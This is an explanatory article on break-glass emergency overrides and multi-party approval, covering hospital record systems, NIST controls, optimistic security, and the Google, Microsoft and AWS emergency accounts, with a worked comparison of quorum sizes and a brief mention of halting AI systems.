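# Break-glass procedures: emergency overrides of multi-party approval, and their use for stopping AI systems

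## What a break-glass procedure is, and what it bypasses

A break-glass procedure is a prearranged way for one person to bypass a normal control in an emergency, provided that doing so raises an alarm and someone else reviews it afterwards. Hospitals use such procedures to open locked patient records, and companies use them to give an administrator access to computer systems when the usual method fails. The name comes from the pane of glass in front of a fire alarm, according to the British Ministry of Justice's *Break Glass Process*. The operator of an AI system that many people rely on may want several people to agree before anyone halts it, but may also need to halt it within minutes. A break-glass procedure is one possible way to meet both needs.

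Patients in Australia can lock all or part of their online health summary, called My Health Record, with an access code. In an emergency, the doctor on duty can override the lock alone. The OAIC (2024), Australia's privacy regulator, illustrates this emergency access function with a patient who arrives unconscious at an emergency department after a car crash. Staff learn the patient's name from a driving licence and a Medicare card, but the hospital has no earlier records. If the patient has set an access code, nobody in the room knows it. In *My Health Record emergency access*, a podcast from the Australian Digital Health Agency, which runs the system, the presenter calls the override a "break glass" function.

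By law, the doctor must reasonably believe that opening the record is necessary to reduce or avert a serious threat to someone's life, health or safety, and that asking for consent is impracticable or unreasonable. A serious threat to public health is a separate ground, for which the doctor does not have to consider consent. Working in an emergency department does not by itself meet the test. The doctor bypasses the consent of one person, the patient, whereas break-glass procedures in computing more often bypass the consent of colleagues.

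### The stages of an override

Long before any emergency, an organisation decides who may break the glass and on what grounds, and puts the emergency credential (the account, password, token or key that the procedure releases) where those people can reach it. Many organisations keep it in privileged-access management (PAM) software, which stores administrator credentials, releases them under rules and records their use. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of safeguards for computer systems from the US standards institute NIST, defines an "emergency account" as one that staff activate quickly in a crisis, perhaps skipping the usual authorisation, for short-term use. It uses "account of last resort" for one that stays available and has no automatic end date. Although a break-glass account is meant for emergencies, it is usually an account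 of last resort, so the access has to expire rather than the account.

In the Australian system, the doctor selects the function and confirms, when prompted, that the legal conditions are met. Other systems require a written reason. For the Summary Care Record, an English counterpart, NHS Digital requires a free-text explanation and gives "the patient is unconscious" as an example. The Ministry of Justice's administrators ask for a fuller explanation, including why the normal route is unavailable, what the organisation could lose, and who would normally give permission.

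The record then opens and the alert goes out. In Australia, the Australian Digital Health Agency is automatically notified of every use, which also appears in the patient's access history, and patients can choose to be notified by text message or email. In the English system, the alert goes to the organisation's privacy officer with the typed reason attached. Emergency access in Australia lasts at most five days, according to the Australian Digital Health Agency's *My Health Record emergency access function*. After that, the patient's settings apply again, and an organisation whose emergency continues has to make a new request. NIST also wants emergency accounts to switch off automatically after a preset period, rather than stay active until an administrator disables them.

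The credential doesn't need to be changed if the doctor used a personal login, but changing it is very important if the procedure released a shared secret, because whoever used the secret now knows it. In a design that Oracle describes for its cloud, staff replace the encrypted key with a new one after each use.

Finally, after-the-fact review is the examination of an override by someone other than the person who used it. NHS Digital enforces this separation in software by preventing staff from closing alerts they caused. The OAIC expects each organisation to keep a register of the time, the circumstances and the reason for not getting consent, and to compare audit logs with local records. Even an override by mistake is a breach that the organisation must report, and unauthorised use can bring civil or criminal penalties.

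People also use the term for procedures that lack the central feature, one person acting alone. The Ministry of Justice's engineers verify a request and seek approval before they touch anything, which can take "days, weeks or months", though approvals given in advance may shorten it. The Oracle design requires three people to act together. One has the password to the key store, another has the password to the key, and a third looks after the machine that holds them. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (Bistolfi, Georgescu and Hodson, 2025), a white paper from a company with a data-access product, recommends a break-glass request that several authorised people approve, followed by a very short period of access. All of these still require other people's consent and try to make it workable in a crisis, while the Australian function drops that requirement. The OAIC recommends consulting a colleague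 where possible, but a doctor who cannot find one may go ahead.

### Quorum approval and the four dangers

Quorum approval requires at least k of n named people to consent to an action. Those people are keyholders, and so is anyone who can break the glass. The smallest version needs two people, and NIST calls it dual authorization or two-person control. At larger scale, engineers at Google describe a programme to remove direct human access to production, the live systems that serve users. Staff there act through automated tools backed by multi-party approval. Cryptographers can build the quorum into the key itself by splitting a secret into pieces that are useless unless at least k are combined. These methods are called multi-party threshold schemes, and NIST published its first call for them in January 2026.

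The most obvious reason to require a quorum is to guard against a rogue insider, a person with legitimate access and bad intentions. Under a two-person rule, the insider needs an accomplice. NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion between the same two people less likely.

Attackers who steal credentials gain an insider's access. Bistolfi and colleagues list recent cases in which attackers used social engineering to take over an employee's account at the software company Retool, and used passwords collected by malware to enter customer accounts at the data company Snowflake. The researchers argue that traditional break-glass accounts invite such attacks because they keep a small set of powerful logins ready at all times, and they cite a breach at Microsoft as proof. But by their own description, the attacker got in through an old test account that had accumulated privileges. The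 breach is a reason to avoid forgotten accounts with too much power, but it is weak evidence against emergency credentials that their owners watch closely.

An honest keyholder who still has their key can be coerced, either by threats to them or their family or by a superior's order that is hard to refuse. A quorum helps because the coercer has to pressure several people at once, any of whom may refuse or call for help. It helps much less when all the keyholders answer to the same superior.

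Multi-party approval can also catch honest mistakes. Commvault's *Multi-Person Authorization to Minimize Insider Threat* rates accidental insiders as a greater data-loss risk than malicious ones, though this claim calls for some caution because Commvault, a backup-software company, sells a product to address the risk. An approver who accepts requests without checking them still makes theft harder but doesn't catch mistakes. The guidance in myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*, a copy of a related NIST control on system changes, therefore calls for two people with the skill to judge whether a change is correct.

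A single-person override removes the quorum's protection against all four dangers together. The alarm and the review remain, and both come after the act.

### The trade-off in numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that five keyholders each have a probability p of answering within ten minutes, independently of one another. The chance that at least k of them answer in time is the sum, for every i from k to 5, of C(5, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)⁵⁻ⁱ, where C(5, i) is the number of ways to choose i people out of five. If three keyholders are needed, with an assumed p of 0.8, the terms are 0.2048, 0.4096 and 0.3277, which add up to 94.2%.

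The same formula measures exposure, the chance that an attacker ends the year controlling enough keyholders to order a stop. In this case, p is now the chance, set at 1%, that the attacker gains control of a given keyholder or that person's credential during the year.

| Approvals needed, out of five | Assembled in ten minutes if p = 0.8 | Assembled in ten minutes if p = 0.5 | Yearly exposure at 1% per keyholder |
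|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99.97% | 96.9% | 4.9% |
| Two | 99.3% | 81.3% | 0.1% |
| Three | 94.2% | 50% | 0.001% |

Requiring three approvals instead of one cuts the exposure about five-thousandfold, but it makes the override more likely to fail in an emergency. How much more likely depends almost entirely on how easy the keyholders are to reach. At p = 0.8, the three-person rule fails in roughly one emergency in seventeen, which some organisations could accept. At p = 0.5, a plausible figure for a holiday weekend, it fails half the time. Requiring two approvals instead of one cuts the exposure fiftyfold. It lowers availability by less than one percentage point when people are easy to reach, and by almost sixteen points when they are not. Under the single-person rule, having ten keyholders means somebody nearly always answers, but it raises the yearly exposure from 4.9% to 9.6%.

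These figures assume that keyholders fail independently, but they often don't, because they work for the same employer, receive the same emails and log in through the same service. If each person's yearly risk stays at 1% but half of it comes from one phishing campaign that catches all five at once, the exposure of the three-person rule rises from 0.001% to 0.5%. The exposure of the single-person rule falls to about 3%, because more of the losses happen at the same time. The three-person rule is still safer, but by a factor of six instead of five thousand.

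A single failure can also make every keyholder unreachable at once. Suppose the phone network or the login service goes down in one emergency out of twenty. At p = 0.8, the chance of reaching at least one keyholder drops from 99.97% to about 95%, and the chance of reaching at least three drops from 94.2% to 89.5%. The true share may be higher than one in twenty, since the outage can itself be the emergency. This risk is a reason to keep an emergency credential that works without the usual network or login service. NIST mentions unavailable network resources as one occasion for using an account of last resort.

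The table therefore overstates the security of quorums in the last column and the dependability of single-person overrides in the first row. Spreading keyholders across different teams, devices and login systems would bring the true figures closer to the calculated ones, probably more than requiring another signature would.

### Dual authorization and audited override

NIST's catalogue includes both dual authorization, AC-3(2), and audited override, AC-3(10), in its access enforcement control, AC-3. Under AC-3(2), an organisation enforces two-person approval for the privileged commands or other actions it selects. Under AC-3(10), it provides a recorded way to bypass automated access controls, for roles and conditions that it defines.

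The guidance on dual authorization in emergencies, under AC-3(2), has softened over time. A security requirements guide on STIG Viewer (2011) advised against dual authorization where public or environmental safety needs an immediate response, because a second approval takes time, but it allowed for organisations that had weighed the matter and found the benefit greater. An older wording of AC-3(2) itself, reproduced by the security company Tenable, effectively exempts such cases by saying that organisations "do not require" dual authorization in them. The current text has no exemption. NIST now asks organisations to "consider the risk" of a two-person rule when safety demands an immediate response, and leaves the decision to them. An operator who wants to drop the second approver in an emergency can therefore still cite NIST on the risk of delay, but can no longer cite it as saying that the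 second approval isn't required.

AC-3(10) covers the override, which NIST restricts to events that threaten human life or an organisation's ability to carry out critical missions or business functions. The older version in CSF Tools' *AC-3* required an organisation to define the conditions for an override; the current version also requires it to define the roles that may use one. NIST does not specify how many people must act, so a procedure that needs one doctor with a login and one that needs three engineers at a key store could both comply. The wording of both controls is still current as of release 5.2.0 of August 2025, whose list of changes does not include AC-3.

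Both controls can apply to the same system, with a quorum for routine actions and an override for emergencies. But AC-3(10) concerns access. Its override lets a person read or do something that was closed to them before, and if they read a medical record, a later review cannot undo that. Stop-only authority, by contrast, is the power to halt a system without any power to change it, read its data or restart it. The fire alarm behind glass is closer to this kind of override, since breaking the glass doesn't unlock a door or let anyone read a file. A thief who steals a stop-only credential can use it only to cause a wrongful stop, which is a halt that is mistaken, malicious or without adequate grounds. That is a nuisance for some systems until somebody turns them back on, but for others, such as one that hospital staff depend on overnight, it could be the worst thing an attacker could do.

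## The case for one person acting at once and answering afterwards

Security staff can usually see the harm an intruder does more easily than the harm from a refusal, because the person who needed access goes without it and the log shows only a denied request. In *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control*, Peisert and Bishop (2010) describe too little access as a denial of service, the usual term for an attack that makes a system unusable, for people trying to do their jobs. Supporters of letting one person act at once start from this harm and argue that some systems should allow access first and review it later.

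### When a refusal is the worse mistake

Dean Povey, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, called this approach "optimistic security" in a paper presented in September 1999 and published in 2000. He opened his talk with an example, which Zurko reports in *New Security Paradigms Workshop (NSPW '99)*. On a stormy night, the only bridge to a hospital is down, and the night staff need information they are not normally allowed to open. The patient dies because a traditional system refuses them access.

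Povey invented the story, and a sceptic could ask why nobody telephones a colleague with the right access. A companion paper, *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix* (Povey, 1999), gives a more ordinary and believable example. An employee with a deadline comes in early and cannot print a project proposal because somebody has changed the printer settings. The system administrator cannot be found. Administrators can prepare a program that performs one privileged task on a user's behalf, but only for needs they foresee. Few would prepare one for rewriting the printer settings, since the need may arise only once. A quorum would not help either, because the employee would have to find several administrators instead of one.

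Povey calls an action questionable if it may be honest but needs privileges that the user doesn't normally have. His example in the talk was reading another person's email, which is sometimes legitimate but more often isn't. Most security systems are pessimistic and refuse anything the rules don't expressly permit. An optimistic system refuses only what the rules mark as dangerous. This approach assumes that most questionable requests are honest and leaves an administrator to deal with the dishonest ones later.

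Whether one person should be allowed to act alone depends on more than the share of honest requests. Suppose, for illustration, that a quorum blocks every misuse. Letting one person act is then better if q × d × R is greater than (1 − q) × M. Here q is the share of override requests that are honest, and d is the increase in the probability that somebody acts in time when one person can act alone. R is the harm from an emergency that nobody answers in time, and M is the harm from one misuse.

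With the five keyholders from the earlier table, going from three approvals to one gives d = 0.058 if each keyholder has an 80% chance of answering, and d = 0.469 if each has a 50% chance. If 95% of requests are honest, the single-person rule is better at the 80% response rate only if a misuse does less than about 1.1 times as much harm as an unanswered emergency. At the 50% rate, it is better even if a misuse does almost nine times as much harm.

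A preventable death is far worse than an improper look at a chart, so a hospital passes this test easily. A bank probably fails it if a refusal delays a payment by an hour and a misuse empties an account. Povey likewise thinks the risk of fraud outweighs the benefits of optimism in financial systems, while in time-critical work such as health care it may be better to "clean up the mess later".

The least reliable number in this calculation is q, the share of requests that are honest. It depends on how the operator runs the procedure, because people decide whether to misuse an override partly by what they expect to happen to them afterwards.

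### Povey's conditions for checking later

*What Should a Good Security Model Be?* (Bykova, 2004) lists Povey's five requirements for any optimistic system: constrained entry points, accountability, auditability, recoverability and deterrents. Constrained entry points limit what a person can reach through the override, and recoverability lets somebody reverse what the person did, so both reduce the harm from misuse. The other three mainly raise the share of requests that are honest. Accountability ties each act to one identified user, and auditability lets a reviewer work out what that user changed. The deterrents Povey mentions include punishment, future loss of the privilege, and simply telling users that they made a mistake.

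These requirements rest on the argument that a named person who must explain an act has reason to behave. That is convincing for a curious employee who wants to keep a job, but much weaker for a thief using a stolen login, because the log then names the victim, or for an insider who plans to leave the country. Zurko's report notes that the technique assumes "a large population of benign cooperating users", which describes hospital staff better than it describes outsiders who obtain their passwords.

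Povey gives the most detailed account of recoverability. He starts from a model by the computer scientists Clark and Wilson, in which users can change data only through well-formed transactions, which are procedures that leave the data valid. A bank clerk, for instance, could post a transfer that debits one account and credits another, but could not type in a new balance. Povey adds the partially-formed transaction, which is allowed to leave the data invalid if a second procedure exists to correct it.

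Optimistic security is less open than its name suggests. Only an administrator can authorise users for a given procedure, and must do so in advance. Somebody must also certify that the procedure for reversing an action works before the system lets anyone take that action. The system authenticates each user and keeps a log of everything needed to reconstruct and reverse what they did. Users can add to this log but not alter existing entries. When a member of the workshop audience asked whether the idea was the same as auditing, Povey replied that he wanted to be optimistic but keep some constraints.

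He also built a prototype, tudo, for the Solaris operating system. If the employee in the printer example used it, tudo would intercept the change to the settings file, check the policy, save what it needed to restore the old version, log the change and let it through. The administrator would later read the log and either keep the new settings or restore the old ones. Since the administrator might also be wrong, Povey leaves it to designers to decide whether the reversal should be reversible too.

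The printer example fits all five conditions, but the hospital example fails on recoverability because nobody can make a nurse forget a diagnosis. Clark and Wilson designed their model to keep commercial data correct, and contrasted this with the military aim of keeping data secret. Bykova's wider test is that optimistic security suits places where the risk of failure or the burden of recovery is low compared with the harm of lacking the privilege. A hospital meets this test only because refusing access can do so much harm. It then relies almost entirely on accountability, auditing and deterrents to protect against misuse. A halted computer service falls between the two examples, since staff can usually restart it but cannot give users back the hours they lost.

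### What happens when a doctor breaks the glass

In the United States, the security rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), at 45 CFR 164.312(a)(2)(ii), requires hospitals and other covered organisations to have procedures for obtaining necessary electronic health information during an emergency. This provision doesn't prescribe a warning screen, a typed reason or an alert. Those come from software suppliers, standards bodies and the hospitals themselves.

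The American Medical Association's *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?* describes the usual arrangement for electronic health records (EHRs). The hospital marks certain charts as needing extra protection. When someone outside the patient's care team tries to open one, a screen interrupts them, and they must enter additional authentication information and document a specific reason before the chart opens.

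At that point nobody has checked whether the reason is true, and a determined liar can type "patient unconscious" as quickly as anyone else. But the screen can deter a curious employee, who learns from it that the hospital will know, and it makes an honest doctor write down the grounds while they are fresh.

The software then creates an audit event. HL7, an organisation that writes standards for exchanging health data, sets out what the event must contain in *Extraordinary User Access (Break the Glass) Security Audit Trigger* (2025), part of a working build of its model for health record systems. The system must record every successful override, with the organisation, the computer system, the triggering event, the date and time, the network address and the rationale. It must also record the user's identity, but only "if known". This exception matters because the procedure depends on someone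 answering for the override. If three doctors share an emergency login, the system can meet the requirement without identifying which of them used it, so the reviewer may not know whom to question.

HL7's list doesn't include notifying a person, so a hospital has to arrange separately for someone to review the event. The AMA describes designated security or compliance staff who monitor each access. With an alert like the one in the English system, another person sees the doctor's explanation within hours or days, while an audit event alone may go unread until a patient complains. Hospital records can help show how often reviewers find misuse.

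### Writing the override into the access policy

A hospital can add an override by giving a few people a second, more powerful login, but the access policy can't limit that login because it sits outside the policy. Researchers have therefore tried to make the override one of the policy's own rules. Ferreira and colleagues did this in 2006 for the patient records of a Portuguese university hospital, and Brucker and Petritsch showed in 2009 how to build break-glass strategies into standard access-control models.

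Many systems use XACML, a standard language for writing access rules. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (Muslim and Grégoire, 2026) describes how XACML handles a request. An enforcement point intercepts the request and passes it to a decision point, which fetches the relevant rules, looks up any missing facts and returns an answer. The enforcement point then grants or denies access to the record.

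An override needs a third possible answer besides permit and deny. This is permit with obligations, which allows the access on condition that the gatekeeper also carries out certain tasks. A simple policy for one patient's chart might have three rules:

- Permit, if the requester belongs to the patient's care team.
- Permit with obligations, if the requester is a doctor on duty who has declared an emergency and given a reason. The gatekeeper must write an audit event, alert the privacy officer and end the access after four hours.
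- Deny everyone else.

Suppose a doctor from another ward asks for the chart at three in the morning. She is on duty, but the decision point returns a deny because she is not in the care team and has not declared an emergency. Since she could still qualify under the emergency rule, the gatekeeper shows her the warning screen instead of an error message. She confirms the emergency and types that the patient has collapsed and cannot speak. The gatekeeper sends a second request with these facts attached, and the decision point returns a permit with obligations. The gatekeeper then logs the event, sends the alert, starts the four-hour clock and opens the chart. A billing clerk who made the same request would not see the warning screen, because the emergency rule covers only doctors on duty. In Povey's terms, the policy treats the doctor's request as questionable and the clerk's as dangerous.

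An emergency override can still fail if the system ranks its rules in the wrong order. XACML lets an organisation choose how to settle conflicts between rules, and under one common setting, deny-overrides, any deny beats any permit. If the patient has filed an instruction that bars doctors outside the care team, the system would then refuse such a doctor even after she typed her reason. The emergency rule therefore has to rank above the patient's instructions. Muslim and Grégoire go further and exclude those instructions from their emergency decision, so that a restrictive or outdated one can't block access. They also compared five earlier designs based on patient consent and found that none provided for emergency access.

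Designers must also decide what happens when an obligation fails. If the alert server is down, a strict gatekeeper will keep the chart closed, which is the refusal the override was supposed to prevent, while a lenient one will open it without telling anybody. It is probably better to open the chart, record the event on the local machine and send the alert once the server recovers. This gives someone misusing the override some extra time before anyone is alerted, but it lets a doctor see an allergy warning while the server is down.

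### How Google limits its own override

Engineers who run large computer services face the same problem with different stakes. In *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of Google's 2020 book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues value breakglass for the same reason Povey does, because it helps people recover from circumstances that nobody foresaw. Their version bypasses the authorization system completely.

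Staff normally work through narrow tools that each perform one defined action, so the log can show exactly what somebody did. A breakglass session may instead give an engineer a general command line, and the log then shows little more than that the session began. A knowledgeable insider can easily get round many of the tools that record what people type, and even a full transcript may be hard to read. Reviewers can therefore learn less from the record of a wider override, which is a strong argument for keeping overrides narrow if people are to answer for their actions afterwards.

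At Google, who reviews breakglass events depends on what the review is meant to find. A team might go through the previous week's events at its weekly meeting, since colleagues know the work well enough to notice someone repeatedly opening a resource they don't need. A central group looks for outside attackers, who may move between teams and leave only one or two odd events in each. Google also asks staff to attach a reference, such as a bug or customer case number, to a sensitive action. Software can then check that the data an employee opened belongs to the customer named in the case. It could do much less with a free-text reason like the one a doctor types.

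The everyday alternative to breakglass is multi-party authorization, Google's name for quorum approval. According to a Google document last updated in June 2026, an engineer who needs privileged access to a production service gives a business justification, and an authorised colleague approves it. For sufficiently sensitive services, the justification must refer to an emergency in progress. The engineer then joins the privileged group for a limited time, typically less than a day. Google monitors both the grants and their use in real time.

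Google engineers run routine commands through "safe proxies", tools that allow only a fixed set of commands. Engineers can list resource use on their own, but need a colleague's approval for commands that Google considers risky, such as deleting data or turning down a service. Google therefore treats shutting something off as dangerous in itself, at least for services that many others depend on.

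Google requires another person's approval, even in an emergency, for its most security-critical systems, which it calls foundational services. The only exception is a lockout, when staff cannot get in by the usual means. One engineer may then open a command line alone, using keys that Google keeps offline on tamper-resistant hardware, and the system records the whole session.

Google's practice counts against the case for single-person action. The company has thought hard about breakglass and published a good deal about it, and it now reserves solo access to its most important systems for a very rare event. But Google can find a second engineer at almost any hour. During one outage, its American teams handed the work to colleagues in Europe. A small hospital on a stormy night can't do that, and by the earlier arithmetic, acting alone is the better choice when colleagues are hard to reach.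 The lockout exception also partly supports Povey's argument, because Google lets one person act when the failure may have disabled the approval system too.

*Emergency Response*, a chapter of Google's earlier book on running reliable services, shows that a single engineer can cause a major outage and start the recovery within minutes. One Friday, an engineer released a configuration change to the infrastructure that protects Google's services from abuse. The change triggered a bug that made nearly all of Google's externally facing systems crash and restart repeatedly. Many internal tools also failed, and some on-call engineers moved to secure rooms with backup access to production. Within five minutes of the release, the engineer noticed complaints about internal access and reversed the change, still unaware of the wider outage. Services began to recover before anyone had formally declared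 an incident.

The engineer was reversing their own change, so the episode is better evidence about speed than about overriding colleagues. Google admits that luck also played a part, because the engineer happened to be watching the right chat channels. Still, the episode supports one part of the case for acting alone, which is that the person closest to a failure often knows enough to act before colleagues have understood the question. Here, a second approver would have needed an explanation that the engineer couldn't yet give.

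The same chapter describes a planned test in which engineers blocked access to one database out of a hundred, and many more services failed than they had expected. They tried to reverse the change and couldn't, because they had never tested the reversal procedure. Restoring access by another method took up to an hour, and Google now requires thorough testing of such procedures before large exercises. The backup tools did work during the Friday outage, but Google concluded that its engineers needed to know them better and test them more routinely. An emergency credential left untested in a safe for three years may no longer work, and the person on duty may not know how to use it.

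### Keeping the prompt rare

The AMA objects to one common use of break-the-glass screens. Many hospital employees are also patients where they work, and some hospitals put the screen in front of the charts of all employees and their immediate families to keep colleagues from looking. A doctor treating a nurse then has to get past the screen. The AMA argues that the extra steps take time from patients, and that the HIPAA privacy rule doesn't specifically require them. It recommends removing the blanket restriction and using the screen only for employees who ask for it.

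The AMA accepts break-the-glass procedures but objects to their overuse. It considers them effective when people outside the health system, such as staff at another hospital's emergency department, open sensitive records, and it is content for them to document a clinical reason first. A defender of single-person overrides can accept most of this, because the prompt also works better when it is rare. If a doctor sees the screen ten times a shift, typing a reason becomes a reflex. A privacy officer can find one improper access among twenty alerts in an afternoon, but probably won't find it among two thousand. Barrett and colleagues also worry that breakglass can become routine for engineers and the audits a formality. They recommend treating frequent use as a sign that the normal tools lack something, and building a safer way to do the task.

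The AMA overlooks a drawback of making the restriction available only on request. Colleagues are drawn to employees' charts because they know the patient, and someone who has just had a worrying diagnosis may not think to request the restriction. A hospital could avoid much of the burden by keeping the screen on employees' charts but automatically exempting the treating team. This depends on accurate lists of who is treating whom, which emergency departments may struggle to keep up to date.

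### Asking for evidence before release

A doctor can easily type a false reason, so Muslim and Grégoire propose replacing typed reasons with measurements from the patient's body. In their design, the doctor logs in and captures the patient's biometric identity, while medical devices send readings such as heart rate, blood oxygen and blood pressure. Software compares the readings with fixed criteria to infer which emergencies are under way, such as cardiac arrest or hypoxia (a shortage of oxygen). A table links each emergency to the relevant categories of medical history, and the doctor may see every category linked to at least one detected emergency.

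A trusted outside authority checks the request and issues a signed digital token that names the doctor, the patient, the permitted categories and how long it is valid. The record system releases only the matching parts of the history and logs the token's use so reviewers can trace the access afterwards. No second doctor has to consent, but someone who wants to read a politician's chart from an office computer would need live readings from the politician, which is a far better barrier than a text box.

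Muslim and Grégoire tested how much of a record the design would release, using artificial data and six kinds of emergency. From a record of 500 items, it released between 35 (7%) for hypoglycaemia, or low blood sugar, and 110 (22%) for trauma. From a record of 1,000 items, it released between 4.5% and 14.6%. The researchers acknowledge that real records may give different results. Holding back something a doctor needs could kill a patient, and the simulation did not measure how often the table would do this.

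The design also brings back the problem Povey began with, because its criteria and table are written in advance and an emergency can fall outside them. If a confused patient has taken an unknown drug but still has normal readings, the software detects no emergency, S is empty, and the doctor may see nothing. The design also needs working sensors, a network and an outside authority that responds in time, any of which could fail on Povey's stormy night. A hospital could get round this by letting the readings open the relevant part of the record automatically and keeping an older route for everything else, in which a named doctor types a reason and answers for it later.

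## The case for requiring a second person even in an emergency

People who want a second person involved in every override start from the risk of stolen logins. If a doctor can use an override just by typing a reason, so can a thief who has that doctor's login. Attackers look for the easiest way in, so if a company requires a quorum for its ordinary administrator accounts but lets one emergency account skip it, they have the most reason to steal the emergency account. On this view, a company whose approvals are too slow for an emergency should speed them up, for example by keeping approvers on duty, rather than drop them.

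Research on account recovery supports the claim about attackers. *SoK* (Blessing, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) surveys how websites let users log in and how they let users recover an account after losing a password or phone. It concentrates on recovery because recovery is often less secure than the normal login, so attackers use it to get in. It also describes an unavoidable trade-off, in which making recovery easier for the owner makes it easier for an attacker to take the account. But most of these are consumer accounts, with recovery pages that anyone in the world can open. The finding therefore applies better to an emergency login that works over the internet than to a key in a company safe, which a thief has to reach in person.

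### Emergency accounts without powers of their own

Bistolfi and colleagues propose a design based on this position. They would replace standing permissions, which stay active indefinitely whether or not anyone needs them, with brief, jointly approved access. Companies often defend standing permissions on the grounds that a few people must be able to repair a failing service immediately in an emergency. The researchers reply that an emergency account doesn't need permissions of its own. In their design, it can only request the same jointly approved access as other accounts. Software switches the permissions on and off, and the security team receives a high-priority alert as soon as anyone activates the emergency account.

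Suppose a thief gets the account's password. With a traditional emergency account, the thief becomes an administrator on logging in and may do damage before anyone reads the alert. With this design, the thief can only submit a request, which warns the company of the attempt and lets the approvers ask the supposed requester what the emergency is.

Britive, which sells access-management software, gives similar but looser advice in *Break Glass Account Management Best Practices* (2024). It recommends removing permanent administrator privileges from emergency accounts "where possible", or else letting the credentials expire and changing them regularly. It also recommends having different people start, approve and carry out an override, again where possible. The qualification matters because an account that can only request permissions is useless when the system that grants them is down.

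### Why the most powerful accounts must survive an outage

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, gives each new customer account a root user with access to everything in it, including billing. According to AWS's *ACCT.02*, nobody can change the root user's ownership permissions. A large customer usually has many accounts under one management account, and can restrict the other accounts' root users by policy or remove their credentials. But those policies do not apply to the management account's root user, according to AWS's *Root Account Protection*.

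Microsoft Entra is the login service behind many companies' email, documents and cloud servers. Its most powerful role, Global Administrator, lets a person manage every user, reset other administrators' passwords and take control of the company's Microsoft cloud servers. That person could shut down or delete almost everything the company runs in that cloud.

A company can't abolish emergency logins, because its normal login system may fail. Most staff reach their cloud accounts through an identity provider, a central service that checks who they are and confirms it to other systems. If it goes down, it can lock out the administrators who would repair it. Microsoft's multi-factor authentication (MFA) service, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password, went down in November 2018. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Using Break Glass Accounts with Microsoft 365 Tenants* (2022) cites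 this outage as a reason to keep an emergency account, since a company that followed good practice and required MFA from every administrator could find them all locked out. AWS's *Break glass access* also covers a disaster in which an organisation loses its entire cloud team.

### Where the guidance lets one person act alone

Microsoft advises each organisation to create at least two emergency accounts with the Global Administrator role. The accounts should exist only in the cloud, so that a failure of the organisation's own servers can't disable them, and should use a different login method from the administrators' everyday accounts. Microsoft recommends a passkey, a cryptographic credential that replaces the password, on a physical security key. It also recommends keeping the role permanently active, which is the opposite of what Bistolfi and colleagues recommend. If administrators had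 to activate the role first, an outage that affected the activation system could lock them out.

Microsoft also tells customers to exempt these accounts from every Conditional Access policy that blocks or restricts sign-in. Such a policy might refuse logins from unapproved devices, and a badly written one could lock out the people who would correct it. According to an answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, the company still requires MFA at its main administration portals, regardless of the customer's own policies. A passkey satisfies that requirement.

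Authorised staff keep the credentials in fireproof safes at separate locations. Every sign-in should alert the other administrators. Microsoft's sample alert rule triggers on a single sign-in and uses the highest available severity. A review team then decides whether the event was a drill, a real emergency or misuse, and reads the logs to see what the person did. The organisation tests the accounts and the alerts at least every 90 days, and again when the relevant staff change.

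None of this requires a second person, so anyone on the authorised list who can open a safe and unlock the key has all the powers of a Global Administrator until a colleague reacts to the alert. The separate safes protect against fire and loss, but they don't split the credential between people. A company could split it by giving one administrator the safe's combination and another the security key's PIN.

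By default, Microsoft does not tie emergency accounts to individuals. It offers individual emergency accounts as an alternative, and these make people more accountable and let them work remotely.

Guidance differs on whether the credentials should expire. *Enterprise users*, part of the Australian Signals Directorate's blueprint for government systems, calls for passwords that never expire. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* calls for new credentials every 90 days and after any change of personnel. An organisation can follow both by turning off automatic expiry and having an administrator change the credentials on Microsoft's schedule. Automatic expiry could disable the account shortly before somebody needs it, but an administrator who changes the credentials can test the new ones immediately.

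AWS describes split custody for the root user, in which one group of administrators has the password, another has the MFA device, and signing in takes a member of each. The customer should split the recovery channels too, because one person who controlled both the email inbox and the phone number that AWS uses to restore access could reset the credentials and sign in alone. A customer can register up to eight MFA devices, which leaves room for spares. AWS's *SEC01-BP02 Secure account root user and properties* also warns against keeping the password anywhere that requires access to the same account.

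AWS recommends this "wherever possible" but doesn't require it, and customers can choose other protections. Wharton Computing, the technology department of the University of Pennsylvania's business school, keeps the root passwords of its linked accounts in a folder shared by one team. It also blocks those root users from doing anything except setting up MFA. This limits what someone could do with a stolen password, but a management account's root user can't be restricted this way.

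AWS gives responders more freedom when the normal login fails. *SEC03-BP03 Establish emergency access process* says customers should require approval from colleagues or managers "as appropriate", at any hour. If the first approver is unavailable, the request should go to a second one and then up the management chain until somebody approves it. In one emergency AWS describes, the identity provider fails for four hours, and somebody must raise the limit on the number of servers to handle a spike in customer traffic.

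To prepare for this, the customer creates a separate AWS account for use only in emergencies and gives each emergency administrator a personal login there. The administrator signs in with a password and an MFA code, switches to an emergency role, and from there switches to a role in the affected account. These steps don't check whether anyone approved the request, so an administrator who skipped the approval could still get in, although the security team should receive an alert if no emergency is open at the time. Microsoft's emergency accounts and AWS's personal emergency logins both let one person act alone. AWS specifically recommends splitting the credential between two people only for the root user.

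### Checking out a password with a colleague's consent

Privileged access management (PAM) software can require a second person's approval before granting access. Companies often call this dual control. Suppose an engineer needs the administrator password for a payroll database at two in the morning. She doesn't know the password, which the PAM system keeps encrypted in a vault. She selects the account, enters a reason and an incident number, and requests an hour of access. The system messages the colleague on duty, who checks the incident and approves the request.

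The system then opens the connection for her, often without showing her the password, and records the session. When she finishes or the hour runs out, it closes the connection and sets a new random password, so any copy she made is useless. Many cloud systems avoid using a password. AWS's *SEC10-BP05 Pre-provision access* describes a version in which an approved user receives temporary credentials and must submit a new request after they expire. AWS recommends this for most security incidents and reserves break-glass access for when the normal login is unavailable.

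How much protection dual control gives depends on its settings. In the approval system of Sonrai Security, a company that sells cloud-security software, a request that nobody answers within an hour also goes to the next level of approvers, and it expires after 24 hours. An hour is far too long to wait when a service is failing. A requester who is also an approver for the same account sees only the approval request, so that they don't have to both justify and approve the same action. This appears to let one person do both jobs, in which case nobody else checks requests from the senior staff who have the most access.

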